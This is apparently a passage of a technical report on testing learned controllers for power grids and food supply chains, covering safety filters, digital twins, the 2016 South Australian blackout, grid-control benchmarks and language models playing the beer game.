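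Barrier-function filters, which don't switch between controllers, can still hold a plant in an undesirable state. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how such filters create unwanted resting points and endless cycles. The freezer room's filter has such a resting point at −18 °C. If the learned controller keeps proposing no cooling, the filter adds only the minimum, and the temperature slowly rises to that limit and stays there. The room stays within its limit but has no margin for a power cut or an open door. Dai and colleagues suggest treating repeated corrections as a warning in their own right, leading to tighter limits or a staff review. For the freezer, an hour of continuous correction could trigger the fallback.

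Many fallbacks may also activate at the same time. If five hundred warehouses reached their thresholds within minutes of one another and all restored full cooling, at 300 kW each, they would add 150 MW of demand. Each switch would be correct for the food in that warehouse, but no monitor measures the combined demand. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* addresses part of this problem with contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its neighbours keep their own guarantees. A warehouse's contract might include the earlier limit of 50 kW a minute on rising demand, and its threshold would then have to allow for the slower return to full cooling.

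### No safe action left

Sometimes no command satisfies the safety condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens when safety requirements conflict with the equipment's limits. Suppose ice on the freezer's coils reduces its maximum cooling to 20% of normal. At −18.1 °C, the filter requires exactly that 20%. At any higher temperature, it requires more than the freezer can deliver, so the calculation has no solution.

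For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues provide tests that engineers can run in advance to find the states in which the filter always has a solution. Keeping the plant in those states prevents the problem as long as the equipment works as assumed. No controller can stop the iced-up freezer from warming, because the room gains 0.5 °C per hour and the compressors can remove only 0.4. The fallback uses the same compressors, so it would fail too. A monitor that measures cooling capacity can help by raising an alarm early, giving staff time to repair the coils or move the food.

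Checking only one step ahead can also let a controller reach a state where it can no longer prevent a failure. For example, a controller might discharge a battery to keep a line from overloading. Each step passes the check until the battery is empty, and then the line overloads with nothing left to relieve it. Malik's shield checks one step ahead, and Malik proposes longer predictions as future work. The Simplex condition avoids this problem in principle, because it requires that the fallback could keep the grid safe from then on. Nobody can calculate exactly which states of a large grid meet that condition, so designers have to use a smaller set that they can calculate.

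Designers should also decide in advance what the system does when every available command would break a limit. A filter can choose the command that breaks the limit by the least. Grids have automatic load shedding for this purpose. A freezer's controller can hand over to staff, who may have an hour to respond, but a grid frequency emergency lasts seconds, which is too short for a person to take over.

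### The price of caution

Every safety margin reduces the freedom that makes a learned controller useful. Suppose the freezer normally runs at −20 °C and saves money by switching off when electricity is expensive. With no margin, it could stay off for 4 hours before the food reached −18 °C. A threshold of −18.375 °C reduces this to 3 hours and 15 minutes. If the owner also allows for an open door and a probe that may read 0.5 °C too cold, the threshold becomes −19.1 °C and the time falls to 1 hour and 48 minutes.

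Better equipment recovers much of the loss. With a check every minute and probes accurate to 0.1 °C, the threshold would be about −18.5 °C, and the freezer could stay off for almost 3 hours. Most of the margin covered the owner's uncertainty about the food, which these changes reduce without making the learned controller any more trustworthy.

Designers also choose when a filter begins to intervene. In the freezer example, raising c from 1 to 2 moves the first intervention from −18.5 °C to −18.25 °C, and lowering c to 0.5 moves it to −19 °C. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial use with a single setting of this kind. The filter keeps the system within its limits as long as disturbances stay below a stated size, and it returns the system to the safe set if it has left. The paper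 also describes a learned approximation that runs faster, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

A guard can also adjust its threshold to current conditions. The freezer could use −18.6 °C while the loading door is open and −18.375 °C while it is shut, provided that the monitor can detect whether the door is open and that a door found shut stays shut until the next check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* applies this idea to the regions from which each fallback can recover.

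Frequent interventions may mean that the learned controller isn't worth its cost. In Zhang's tests, the optimisation program took over in three quarters of the runs, and the operator would need enough computing power to run it at any hour. The learned controller would then be justified only if, in ordinary conditions, it were faster or cheaper than the fallback, which the operator must maintain anyway.

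## Digital twins as test beds

Proofs, safety filters and fallback thresholds all depend on a model of the plant. Engineers can also test a new controller on such a model by having it run a simulated cold store or grid, where a mistake won't spoil food or cut off customers' power. The test is informative only if the model predicts how the real plant would respond to commands it has never received.

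### What makes a model a digital twin

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, updated with data from that system and used to inform decisions about it. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) distinguishes a twin from an ordinary simulation by its two-way link: data from the system update the model, and the model's results change the system, either automatically or through a person. ISA, an association of automation engineers, uses the term "digital shadow" for a model that receives data automatically but sends nothing back.

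A program that simulates a typical refrigerated warehouse is an ordinary simulation. If it is corrected every few minutes with readings from a real warehouse's probes, it becomes a digital shadow. If its predictions also determine when the warehouse's owner offers reserve to the grid, it is a digital twin. The N-1 check in a grid control room comes close to this definition because it starts from the grid's present state and operators change the dispatch in response to its results. The check is much older than the term "digital twin", which emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA.

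The committee considers a twin untrustworthy without verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification here means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly, while validation, as before, means checking the model against the real world. Uncertainty quantification gives each prediction a range, such as 4.6 °C give or take 0.15 °C, and traces that range to causes like probe errors or unrecorded door openings. All three must continue while the twin is in use, because a new sensor, storage rack or kind of decision can invalidate an earlier check.

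Practice falls short of this. The National Academies committee found no common standards for reporting such checks, and people at several of its meetings said that the publicity for digital twins exceeds the evidence of their success.

### Forecasts and interventions

A model can forecast a plant well and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes the controls. For example, staff might run a cold store's cooling at 50% on mild days, when the store averages 3.0 °C, and at 90% on hot days, when it averages 3.4 °C. A model fitted only to cooling level and store temperature will forecast accurately as long as staff keep running the cooling this way. But in that data more cooling goes with a warmer store, so a controller that relied on the model would turn the compressors down in a heatwave to try to cool the store.

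Recording the outdoor temperature solves this case, but the same problem arises with causes that nobody records, such as a door that staff prop open on busy days. Cornish, Taufiq and Doucet (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, therefore define a correct twin as one that predicts the response to interventions. They point out that records of normal operation can't certify that a twin is correct in this sense without further assumptions, for instance that no unrecorded factor affected both the action and its outcome.

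Such records can still show that a twin is wrong, and Cornish and colleagues provide a statistical test for this. In a simplified example, a store has received 100 warm deliveries, and staff chose full cooling for 60 of them. In 30 of those 60 cases, the food was cold enough within two hours. If staff had chosen full cooling every time, between 30 and 70 deliveries would have been cold in time, since full cooling might have worked for anywhere from none to all of the other 40. A twin that predicts success in 90% of cases under full cooling is therefore almost certainly wrong, whatever reasons the staff had for their choices. A twin that predicts 60% passes the test but could still be wrong.

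Confirming a digital twin's predictions requires deliberate interventions on the real plant. Warehouse operators can make small set-point changes at randomly chosen times and compare the results with what the twin predicted. Grid operators have much less freedom, because they can't cause short circuits on a working network to test a twin.

### Testing a controller on a twin

The test starts with the decision and the quantities that matter for it. In the warehouse, the decision is when to cut power by 200 kW for an hour. The quantities are the temperature of the warmest pallet, which must stay at or below 5 °C, and the power actually cut. A twin that predicts the monthly electricity bill to within 1% may still be useless for this decision.

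Engineers then calibrate the twin on one period, say March to June, and check it on disturbances from July and August. They should keep whole periods separate rather than pick random hours for the check, because almost every random hour would have a near-identical neighbour in the calibration data, making the twin look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the check includes 40 deliberate one-hour cuts, and the twin's largest error in the peak food temperature is 0.15 °C. The engineers can allow for an error of that size by accepting the controller only if the simulated food stays at or below 4.85 °C. If the next cut is of the same kind as those 40, the chance that the twin's error will be the largest so far is 1 in 41. That is far too high for a safety function, so the warehouse also needs its independent thermostat.

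The scenarios should include ordinary weeks, rare events such as a delivery at 8 °C while a probe is broken, and worst cases. Random sampling tends to miss the worst cases, as Venzke and colleagues found for power dispatch, so an optimisation program should search the stated operating conditions for the combination that makes the food warmest. The controller must also run in a closed loop with the twin, so that its commands change the temperatures it receives next. Replaying recorded temperatures doesn't allow this. Xie lists scenario-based stress tests and closed-loop validation among the evidence that grid studies mostly lack.

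Tests should run the existing controller through the same scenarios as the learned one. An error in the twin partly cancels out of the comparison if both controllers take the plant through similar states, but not if the learned controller makes deeper cuts than anyone has tried before. Those cuts may be the source of its savings.

The result holds only under stated conditions, such as outdoor temperatures up to 38 °C, cuts of up to an hour and a warehouse between 40% and 90% full. After deployment, the owner keeps comparing the twin's predictions with measurements. If errors above 0.15 °C become much more frequent than 1 in 41, either the twin or the warehouse has changed, and the test results no longer apply.

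### How model errors grow

A test on a twin usually covers many steps, and each step starts from the twin's own previous prediction. Let ε be the largest error the twin makes in one step when it starts from the true state. Let L be the largest factor by which a difference between two states can grow in one step. After one step, the error is at most ε. In the next step, that error becomes at most L·ε and the twin adds up to ε more. After H steps, the total is at most

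ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

The second form holds when L is not 1. With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the bound is about 0.57 for L = 1.1 and about 0.09 for L = 0.9. After 40 steps, the bound reaches 4.4 for L = 1.1, while for L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1 however long the simulation runs.

A twin is therefore much better suited to testing stable systems. In a cold store where each control step leaves 80% of any deviation, L is 0.8 and the error can never exceed five times the one-step error ε. If ε is 0.03 °C, the error is at most 0.15 °C. Shop stock is a borderline case, with L equal to 1. If the twin misses two broken cartons of milk a day, it is wrong by 40 cartons after 20 days, unless staff count the shelves and correct it. In an unstable system, such as a grid close to voltage collapse, a small error can soon make a simulation useless.

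Frequent updating can hide a digital twin's errors. A twin that receives new measurements every five minutes only has to predict five minutes ahead, so its published accuracy may be excellent. But when engineers test an untried controller, the plant provides no measurements of what that controller would have caused, so the twin has to run for hours without correction.

L also depends on the controller. An existing controller may stabilize the plant enough that errors in the twin shrink over time, while a learned controller that reacts too strongly makes the same errors grow. The bound is useful only for systems without sudden switches. Suppose a device trips when voltage falls below 85%. If the twin predicts 85.1% and the grid is at 84.9%, the device trips in the grid but not in the twin, and the two then diverge sharply.

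### The South Australian blackout of 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia, and the resulting faults made the voltage dip six times in about two minutes. Each dip was within the limits that wind turbines can normally ride through. But eight wind farms also had a protection setting that limited how many dips they would ride through in a given time. The limit was two dips in two minutes at five of the farms, and five dips at the other three.

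Turbines that exceeded their limit disconnected, stopped or reduced their output. Together with a ninth wind farm that was slow to recover, they cut generation by 456 MW in less than seven seconds, according to *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report by Australia's grid operator, AEMO. Flow over the main link from neighbouring Victoria rose sharply to replace the lost power, and a protection scheme disconnected the link 0.7 seconds after the last reduction. South Australia was then about 1,000 MW short of its 1,826 MW demand. Frequency fell too quickly for automatic load shedding to stop it, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

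AEMO had not known about the protection setting. None of the computer models submitted for the affected wind farms contained it, so a simulation of the same six dips would have shown the turbines still running. Developing any controller, learned or not, on those models would have prepared it for a storm in which the wind farms stayed on.

To validate the models, AEMO compared them with commissioning tests and, over the following years, with recordings of real network faults. It seldom tested ride-through by causing a fault, because that would have put the network and the turbines at risk. Its own studies concentrated on the deepest and longest faults. All of this evidence concerned single dips, but the missing setting takes effect only after a turbine has counted too many dips, so the models could match every recorded fault and still wrongly predict how the turbines would respond to the storm.

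The blackout gave AEMO measurements from conditions it could rarely observe, and these revealed further errors in the wind farm models. One wind farm's model recovered almost instantly after a fault, while the real farm took up to nine seconds. Across all the models, simulated power fell less than real power and recovered faster. AEMO concludes that the limits it had calculated for the link to Victoria were therefore too optimistic. They would have been too optimistic even if every turbine had ridden through all six voltage dips.

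Another wind farm shows how a good model can fail when equipment switches modes suddenly. Its turbines enter ride-through mode when voltage drops below 85% of normal. In AEMO's most detailed simulation, the voltage fell just below that level in one fault but stayed just above it in the next, so an error of a fraction of a percent made the simulated turbines miss a switch that the real ones made. To reproduce the blackout, AEMO had to insert the disconnections by hand at their recorded times. AEMO could then use the simulation to explain that storm, but the simulation still had no rule for predicting how the turbines would behave in a different one.

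Changing the settings was quick. The five most sensitive wind farms can now ride through at least six voltage dips in two minutes. On 3 March 2017, those that were running stayed connected through three severe faults in two seconds. AEMO believes some or all of their turbines would probably have disconnected with the old settings.

### Model validation rules after the blackout

A 2017 change to Australia's national electricity rules widened the model data that AEMO can demand from plant owners. AEMO's 2018 guidelines require detailed models that simulate fast electrical transients, as well as the simpler models used for large studies. Another 2018 rule requires new generators to ride through repeated faults, with a minimum of six disturbances in five minutes and up to 15 to meet the higher of two standards.

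North America already had rules on model validation when the South Australian blackout happened. NERC's standards require owners of larger generators to check their models of voltage and frequency control against tests or recorded events about every ten years. Another standard, approved in 2014 and in force since 2017, requires planners to compare their system-wide model with the system's real behaviour at least once every two years. A check against a single fault would probably have missed South Australia's counting rule, however often the owners repeated it.

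Solar and wind plants in the United States have reduced their output during faults in ways their models hadn't predicted. In October 2023, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write new standards for plants that connect to the grid through power electronics. The standards cover data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance during faults, with deadlines from 2024 to 2026.

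These rules can require a manufacturer to include its protection settings in a model, but they can't reveal an interaction the manufacturer has never noticed. A learned controller at a battery or solar farm adds to the difficulty, because its owner would have to give the operator the new decision rule after every retraining.

### Fast learned models of the grid

Detailed simulations are slow, which limits how many scenarios engineers can try. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme begun in November 2025, is funding neural networks that imitate such simulations but run much faster. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces a three-year project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Utilities will supply operating data for it, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based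 Electric Grid Model*. Arizona State University leads another Genesis project to develop what ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes as a faster tool for planning scenarios.

Public claims about these projects focus on speed. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that studies of where to connect data centres now take minutes instead of months or years. In it, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven calls the predictions accurate and robust, but the article contains no error figures.

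Running more scenarios reduces uncertainty about how a controller performs on the simulated grid, but not about whether the simulation matches the real grid. If a controller survives a billion randomly chosen scenarios, the earlier rule of 3 divided by the number of trials puts its failure probability on the simulated grid below about three in a billion. The South Australian models did not include wind farms switching off after a third voltage dip, so even a billion runs would not have shown it.

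GENCO, from IBM Research and partners including Brookhaven, is the best documented of the models. It calculates power flow, meaning how much power each line carries, up to 30 times faster than a conventional AC program, with physical imbalances similar to those of the simpler DC approximation. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* also reports that GENCO finds low-cost generator settings up to 85 times faster, at a cost within 0.3% of the best. The developers tested it on the layout of Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus network with a year of operating data. This is better evidence than tests on synthetic grids alone, but a year of ordinary operation mainly tests how well the model reproduces states the grid has already been in.

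Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, compared three learned models (GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM) with a conventional AC program under four interventions: adding lines, removing lines, lengthening lines and raising the load. GridSFM is a network with 15 million parameters, trained on more than 50 grid layouts according to *GridSFM* (2026). The table compares the three models' errors with those of the DC approximation, which any useful replacement should beat.

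| Model and grid | Intervention | Error before, relative to DC | Error after, relative to DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO, retrained for a 118-bus grid | 12 lines made ten times longer | 7.6 times smaller | More than 2 times larger |
| LUMINA, 118 buses | 12 lines made six times longer | 5 times smaller | 1.8 times larger |
| LUMINA, 2,000 buses | Load raised to the grid's limit | 2.5 times smaller | 16 times larger |
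| GridSFM, 2,000 buses | Load raised to the grid's limit | Smaller | Still smaller |

GridSFM did best here, partly because its training had covered heavier loads than LUMINA's, but it failed in a different test. After Jolotia and Pareek added one short, heavily loaded line to the 2,000-bus grid, GridSFM's settings pushed nearby generators far beyond the range in which they can support voltage. The average violation rose from 23% to 482% of that range. The error in generation cost, the measure GridSFM's developers had reported, stayed at 1.1% and so did not reveal the problem. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) starts from the same concern and measures violations of the network limits as well as cost.

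Adding lines caused more trouble than losing them. Jolotia and Pareek offer an explanation based on the DC equations. Removing a line weakens the connections in a grid, and any average of weakened grids is also weakened, so no mixture of outage examples resembles a grid with an extra line. Retraining helped to a limited extent, but even after 250,000 solved examples from the 118-bus grid, GENCO's error on grids with an added line was more than ten times its error on the original grid.

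The models also fail silently. Line lengths are not among LUMINA's inputs, so its output stayed the same however long the lines became. When load rose 10% above the maximum the 2,000-bus grid can serve, GridSFM still produced settings, although no valid solution exists at that load. A conventional program would have reported that it found no solution.

GENCO's developers recommend screening all the scenarios with the learned model, using a power balance check to flag suspicious answers, and solving those scenarios again with a conventional AC program. This safeguard is sensible, but the check must respond to the error in question. LUMINA's power imbalance stayed at 136 MW at every line length, so a threshold loose enough to accept its good answers would also have accepted the bad ones. Neither the check nor the conventional program can detect a protection setting that is missing from the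 data they share.

All three models calculate a steady state, the balance a grid reaches once everything has settled. They can help planners choose sites for data centres or test a controller that changes set points every five minutes, but they can't simulate the seven seconds in which South Australia lost its wind farms. GENCO's partners hope to extend the approach to simulate changes over time.

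### Greenhouses, refrigerated produce and dairies

The National Academies committee includes farms among the systems for which twins could be valuable. The accuracy a food twin needs depends on the decision it supports. Suppose a grower has two similar greenhouse compartments and replaces the sodium lamps in one with LEDs, which give off less heat. That compartment then uses 40% more energy for heating than the other. A twin that predicts each compartment's heating energy to within 5% would put the increase between about 27% and 55%, which is accurate enough for planning the winter's fuel.

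If the same twin's air temperature predictions are typically off by 2 °C, it is too inaccurate to use for approving a controller that must keep the air within a degree of its target. The grower can easily test how well the twin predicts the effects of commands, for instance by opening the vents for ten minutes on mild afternoons and comparing the measured change in humidity with the prediction. Those tests wouldn't show how accurate the twin is on freezing nights, when a mistake does the most damage.

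For refrigerated produce, a model can use a truck's temperature readings to estimate things a thermometer can't measure, such as the remaining shelf life of strawberries. If the readings arrive automatically but the results never change the truck's settings, the model is a digital shadow. It reconstructs the journey that took place, so on its own it doesn't show whether a different set point on the second day would have saved the fruit. To test the model's predictions about other set points, researchers could ship matched pallets at different set points and compare their measured quality on arrival with the predictions.

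A processing plant can run so steadily that its records don't show how it responds to interventions. A dairy, for example, normally runs its pasteuriser pump at one speed, so a year of records may contain no information about what happens at a higher one. A twin fitted to those records could predict the milk's temperature to a tenth of a degree and still miss the effect of faster flow on heating and holding time. To check this, the dairy can run water through the equipment when it isn't processing milk, vary the pump speed and compare the results with the twin's predictions. Water heats and flows a little differently from milk, but the test puts no food at risk, and grid operators have no comparable way to test a twin.

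### Training and testing on the same twin

A controller that learns by trial and error on a twin also learns the twin's mistakes. If the twin underestimates how fast food warms near the door, long power cuts look safer than they are, and training rewards the controller for making them. A test on the same twin then wrongly shows that the cuts are safe, because it repeats the mistake.

The effect grows with the amount of searching. Suppose a training program compares 1,000 strategies that would all produce the same peak temperature in the real store. The twin's estimate for each strategy is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the program picks the strategy with the lowest estimate. The largest underestimate among 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the chosen strategy's peak temperature appears about 0.65 °C lower than it really is. Rerunning that strategy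 on the same twin doesn't remove the bias, because the error is the same each time. A second twin with independent errors would, on average, show no such bias.

Shamseldein's grid study has this weakness because it used the same simulated grid for training and testing. One remedy is to vary the twin during training, for example by drawing the warming rate at random from 0.2 to 0.6 °C per hour, so that a strategy can't succeed by exploiting one exact value. Another is to keep a separate twin for the final test, preferably one that other people built from different data.

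It is hard to make a second twin independent of the first. AEMO ran two different simulation programs, one far more detailed than the other, and both lacked the wind farms' counting rule because it was missing from the manufacturers' models. A second twin also loses its value if engineers adjust the controller whenever it fails the final test and then try again, because they are in effect training on that twin as well. The evidence should therefore also include tests that no twin can influence, such as connecting the real control equipment or running the controller on live data without applying its commands.

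## What simulation experiments have found

Researchers have run learned controllers on simulated grids and supply chains for years. Most grid experiments used a single program to control the whole network. A few ran many controllers side by side, and some of those went badly even though no single controller was obviously at fault. These results apply to real grids and supply chains only as far as the simulators match them.

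### A simulated grid for control programs

Grid2Op, the simulator that Malik used to test a shield, comes from RTE, the French transmission operator. It runs in five-minute steps. At each step, the control program receives the flow on every line, the output of every generator and the demand at every substation. It can then switch a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation or, at a cost, change what generators produce. Grid2Op then calculates the resulting power flow. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and the run ends as soon as any customers lose supply.

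Rearranging substations is attractive because it costs almost nothing. Each substation has two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and customers connect, and moving a line from one bar to the other changes the path that power takes. The large number of choices makes this difficult. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, count 55 possible actions at a substation with seven connections, and more than 65,000 arrangements at single substations in the larger test grids.

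The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions used this kind of task every year from 2019 to 2023. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the late-2020 competition, which attracted over 300 participants. Each program had to run a grid for 24 separate weeks that its developers had never seen. A program scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting only as long as a program that did nothing, and 80 for keeping everyone supplied to the end of the week. The last 20 points rewarded cheaper operation, and no team earned any.

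The competition had two tracks. In one, an opponent program cut heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable power differed from the shares in the training data. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. In nine of the 24 weeks with line cuts, none of the leading programs kept the power on for the whole week. Nearly all nine were in winter, when demand is highest. Two of the nine looked almost impossible to complete with the permitted actions, so even a perfect controller would probably have scored below 80.

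### What the winning programs combined

None of the top ten teams in either track let a neural network act alone. Their programs did nothing while every line was well below its limit, though many restored the original layout when they could. When a line came close to overloading, a typical program used a neural network to pick the most promising actions from a shortlist of at most 1,000, which the developers had narrowed down from more than 70,000. It then simulated those actions and carried out the best one.

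How much the learning added is debatable. The second-place program in the renewables track used no learning. It simulated a fixed list of 200 useful actions and finished less than two points behind Baidu.

The line cuts show what happens when a disturbance is missing from training. The table gives scores on two versions of the competition that differ only in whether the opponent is present.

| Program | Trained with line cuts | Score without line cuts | Score with line cuts |
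|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China, third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Earlier Baidu program | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |

The earlier Baidu program lost two thirds of its score when lines began to fail. The programs also differ in design, so training may not explain the whole gap. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of training better by comparing the same learning method trained with and without an opponent that cuts lines. Training with line cuts helped only slightly when lines failed, and it hurt performance when they didn't. Malik's unshielded policy also did worse after an outage, lasting 164 of 200 steps in ordinary conditions and about 50 after a forced outage.

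These programs can perform unevenly, as one simulated December morning shows. The opponent cut a very high-voltage line at 6 a.m., and over the next four hours the winning Baidu program made 20 changes, some in sequences too long for human operators to work out easily. It was the only program to keep the power on. Then the opponent cut another line, and the program failed to keep the grid running in a situation that a human could probably have handled. Marot and colleagues therefore favor using such a program as an assistant rather than putting it in charge.

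### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the competition's test grids, most recently in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). The smallest, with 14 substations, is nearly solved. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) combined a neural network with a search that tries out sequences of actions in the simulator before choosing one. Their best version kept this grid running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week test. In a separate comparison, a search without the neural network's guidance reached almost 90%. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang suggest that the performance may come more from the search and physics-based rules than from the learned policy.

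A controller with a survival rate of 98.43% is not yet safe. If the failures came at random moments, each one cut off half of a four-week run on average, so about 3% of the runs ended in a blackout. That is roughly one blackout every two and a half years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about five times the highest rate allowed at the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508. The comparison is rough, and it somewhat understates the controller's performance, because this test grid lasts only about three days without intervention.

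Larger grids with sudden outages remain much harder to control. Marchesini and colleagues, a group that includes staff of grid operators in France, Germany and Britain, tested standard learning methods on a simulated month. With help from simple operator rules, such as doing nothing while all lines are below 95% of their limits, the best method kept the 14-substation grid running for 99% of the month. On grids of 36 and 118 substations with sudden line failures, it lasted 29% and 28% of the month with the rules, and 6% and 4% without them. Programs penalised for limit violations during training did worse and violated the limits more severely than the others. The methods were basic and had at most 48 hours of training, so these scores don't represent the best that specialists can do.

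Specialised methods do better. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained one network to predict how heavily the lines would be loaded after each possible action, and a second to choose among the actions predicted to be safest. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions, this method earned 94.6% of the reward of a program that simulates the actions exhaustively, and took 0.9 milliseconds per step compared with the program's 184. A faster controller can evaluate more possibilities before a line trips.

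Grid2Op leaves out some of the hardest parts of grid control. Its opponent cuts lines at random, which doesn't replace a full N-1 check. Its five-minute steps are too long to show what happens in the seconds after a generator fails. In all of these experiments, a single program controls the whole grid.

### RAND's grid with many AI adopters

On a real grid, many companies would adopt learned controllers, each at its own pace and for its own profit. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), models this as a game between power generators and load aggregators, which are companies that manage the demand of many customers. Each player chooses an amount of power and receives its own profit, minus a large penalty if total supply and demand don't match. The whole system's score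 is the benefit of the power consumed, minus the cost of generating it and the same penalty.

Players take turns at random, and each chooses according to a rule that usually favours good actions but sometimes picks bad ones:

probability of an action ∝ e^(T × payoff of that action)

Players with a higher T pick the best action more reliably. In the most relevant experiment, T is the same for everyone, and the only difference is that players with AI consider every amount, while players without it consider only amounts close to their current one.

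Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns at each of five levels of adoption, from one generator and one aggregator with AI up to twelve of each. With one of each, the system improved slowly. With three, it reached its best score faster and mostly stayed there. From about six, a growing number of runs fell from the best score to a far worse one. The exact threshold is unclear because the working paper also describes the system as still fairly stable with six of each. The paper doesn't give the total number of players, so the threshold can't be stated as a share of the market.

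The proposed cause is that a player with an unrestricted choice occasionally makes a huge, bad move, and the next players may be unable to compensate because they can move only a little. Mistakes by players with a narrow range are small enough for others to correct.

The decline may not require the "critical mass" of adopters that Tapia and colleagues describe. Suppose, for illustration, that a player with AI makes a disastrous move once in 1,000 turns and that the system never recovers. About 22% of 1,000-turn runs would then include a disaster if a quarter of the players have AI, 39% if half do, and 63% if all do. This steady rise in damage with adoption would be hard to distinguish from a threshold with only 50 runs per adoption level.

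The finding depends heavily on the model's assumptions. When the researchers restricted players with AI to small moves, the decline disappeared, although the system settled at a lower score than it had with one or three unrestricted adopters. They also tested AI that decides faster, communicates more reliably or picks the best action more often, and none of these caused a decline. But they tested each capability separately, so they did not find out what happens when players have both a wide choice of moves and better judgement, the combination a company buying such a system would expect.

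The RAND researchers adapted another team's model and could not fully reproduce its results. The earlier study had found only the low-scoring state, while RAND's copy also has a much better one. The instability is therefore a move out of a state that the original study never reported. In a popular summary, RAND overstates the model by describing it as a working power grid, though it has no lines that can overload and no cascading failures. The experiment shows one way in which adoption could harm a grid, but it can't be used to predict the level of adoption at which real grids would be harmed.

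### The bullwhip effect in food supply

Food supply chains can become unstable even if no controller makes a mistake. In the bullwhip effect, orders vary more than sales do, and the variation grows at each step from the shop to the producer.

Suppose a shop normally sells 40 loaves a day. Its ordering program forecasts daily sales as the average of the last five days, and keeps stock plus outstanding orders at two days of forecast sales. One day the shop sells 50 loaves. The average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the program orders 54 loaves, which is 14 more than usual after only 10 extra sales. Five days later, with sales back at 40, the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the program orders 36. The bakery's orders rise more than the shop's sales did, then dip below 40 even though sales never did.

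In general, let L be the lead time in days and p the number of days in the average. Each order is then

order = today's sales + (L/p) × (today's sales − sales p days ago)

If sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders is the variance of sales multiplied by

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) proved that this is a lower bound, since safety stocks can only add to the variation. With a lead time of 2 and a forecast window of 5, the variance is at least 2.12 times as large after one stage. After four such stages, the variance is at least 20 times as large, so a typical swing is about 4.5 times as large.

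A longer forecast window reduces how much swings in orders grow along the supply chain. With a window of 20 days instead of 5, the amplification factor per stage falls to 1.22, but the shop then responds slowly to a real change in demand. A learned forecaster that reacts quickly to recent sales acts like a short window. It may well reduce the shop's own stockouts while passing larger swings to the supplier.

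Sharing information also helps, but only partly. If all four stages forecast from the shop's sales instead of from the orders they receive, the lead times add up to 8 and the formula gives a factor of about 9 instead of 20. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Croson and Donohue, in which sharing inventory information with human participants also reduced the bullwhip effect without removing it.

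### Language models in the beer game

That study used the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides every week how much to order from the next one in the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill. Human players reliably overreact, according to *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026).

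In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language models and played 30 identical games of 25 weeks with each model. Customers bought 4 units a week at first and then 8.

| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
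|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without training, GPT-5 mini's average costs in the game were 33% lower than those of student teams, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. But each untrained model's worst run cost about twice its average, even though the game was the same every time. None of these is a leading model of late 2026, so the cost figures will date quickly, but the cause of the variation is more likely to persist.

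Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units a week, but orders still varied from run to run, more so further up the chain and later in the game. The variation could only have come from the models' own decisions, which each stage passed on to the next as if they were changes in demand. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. The researchers conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, for instance because they ignored goods already on the way.

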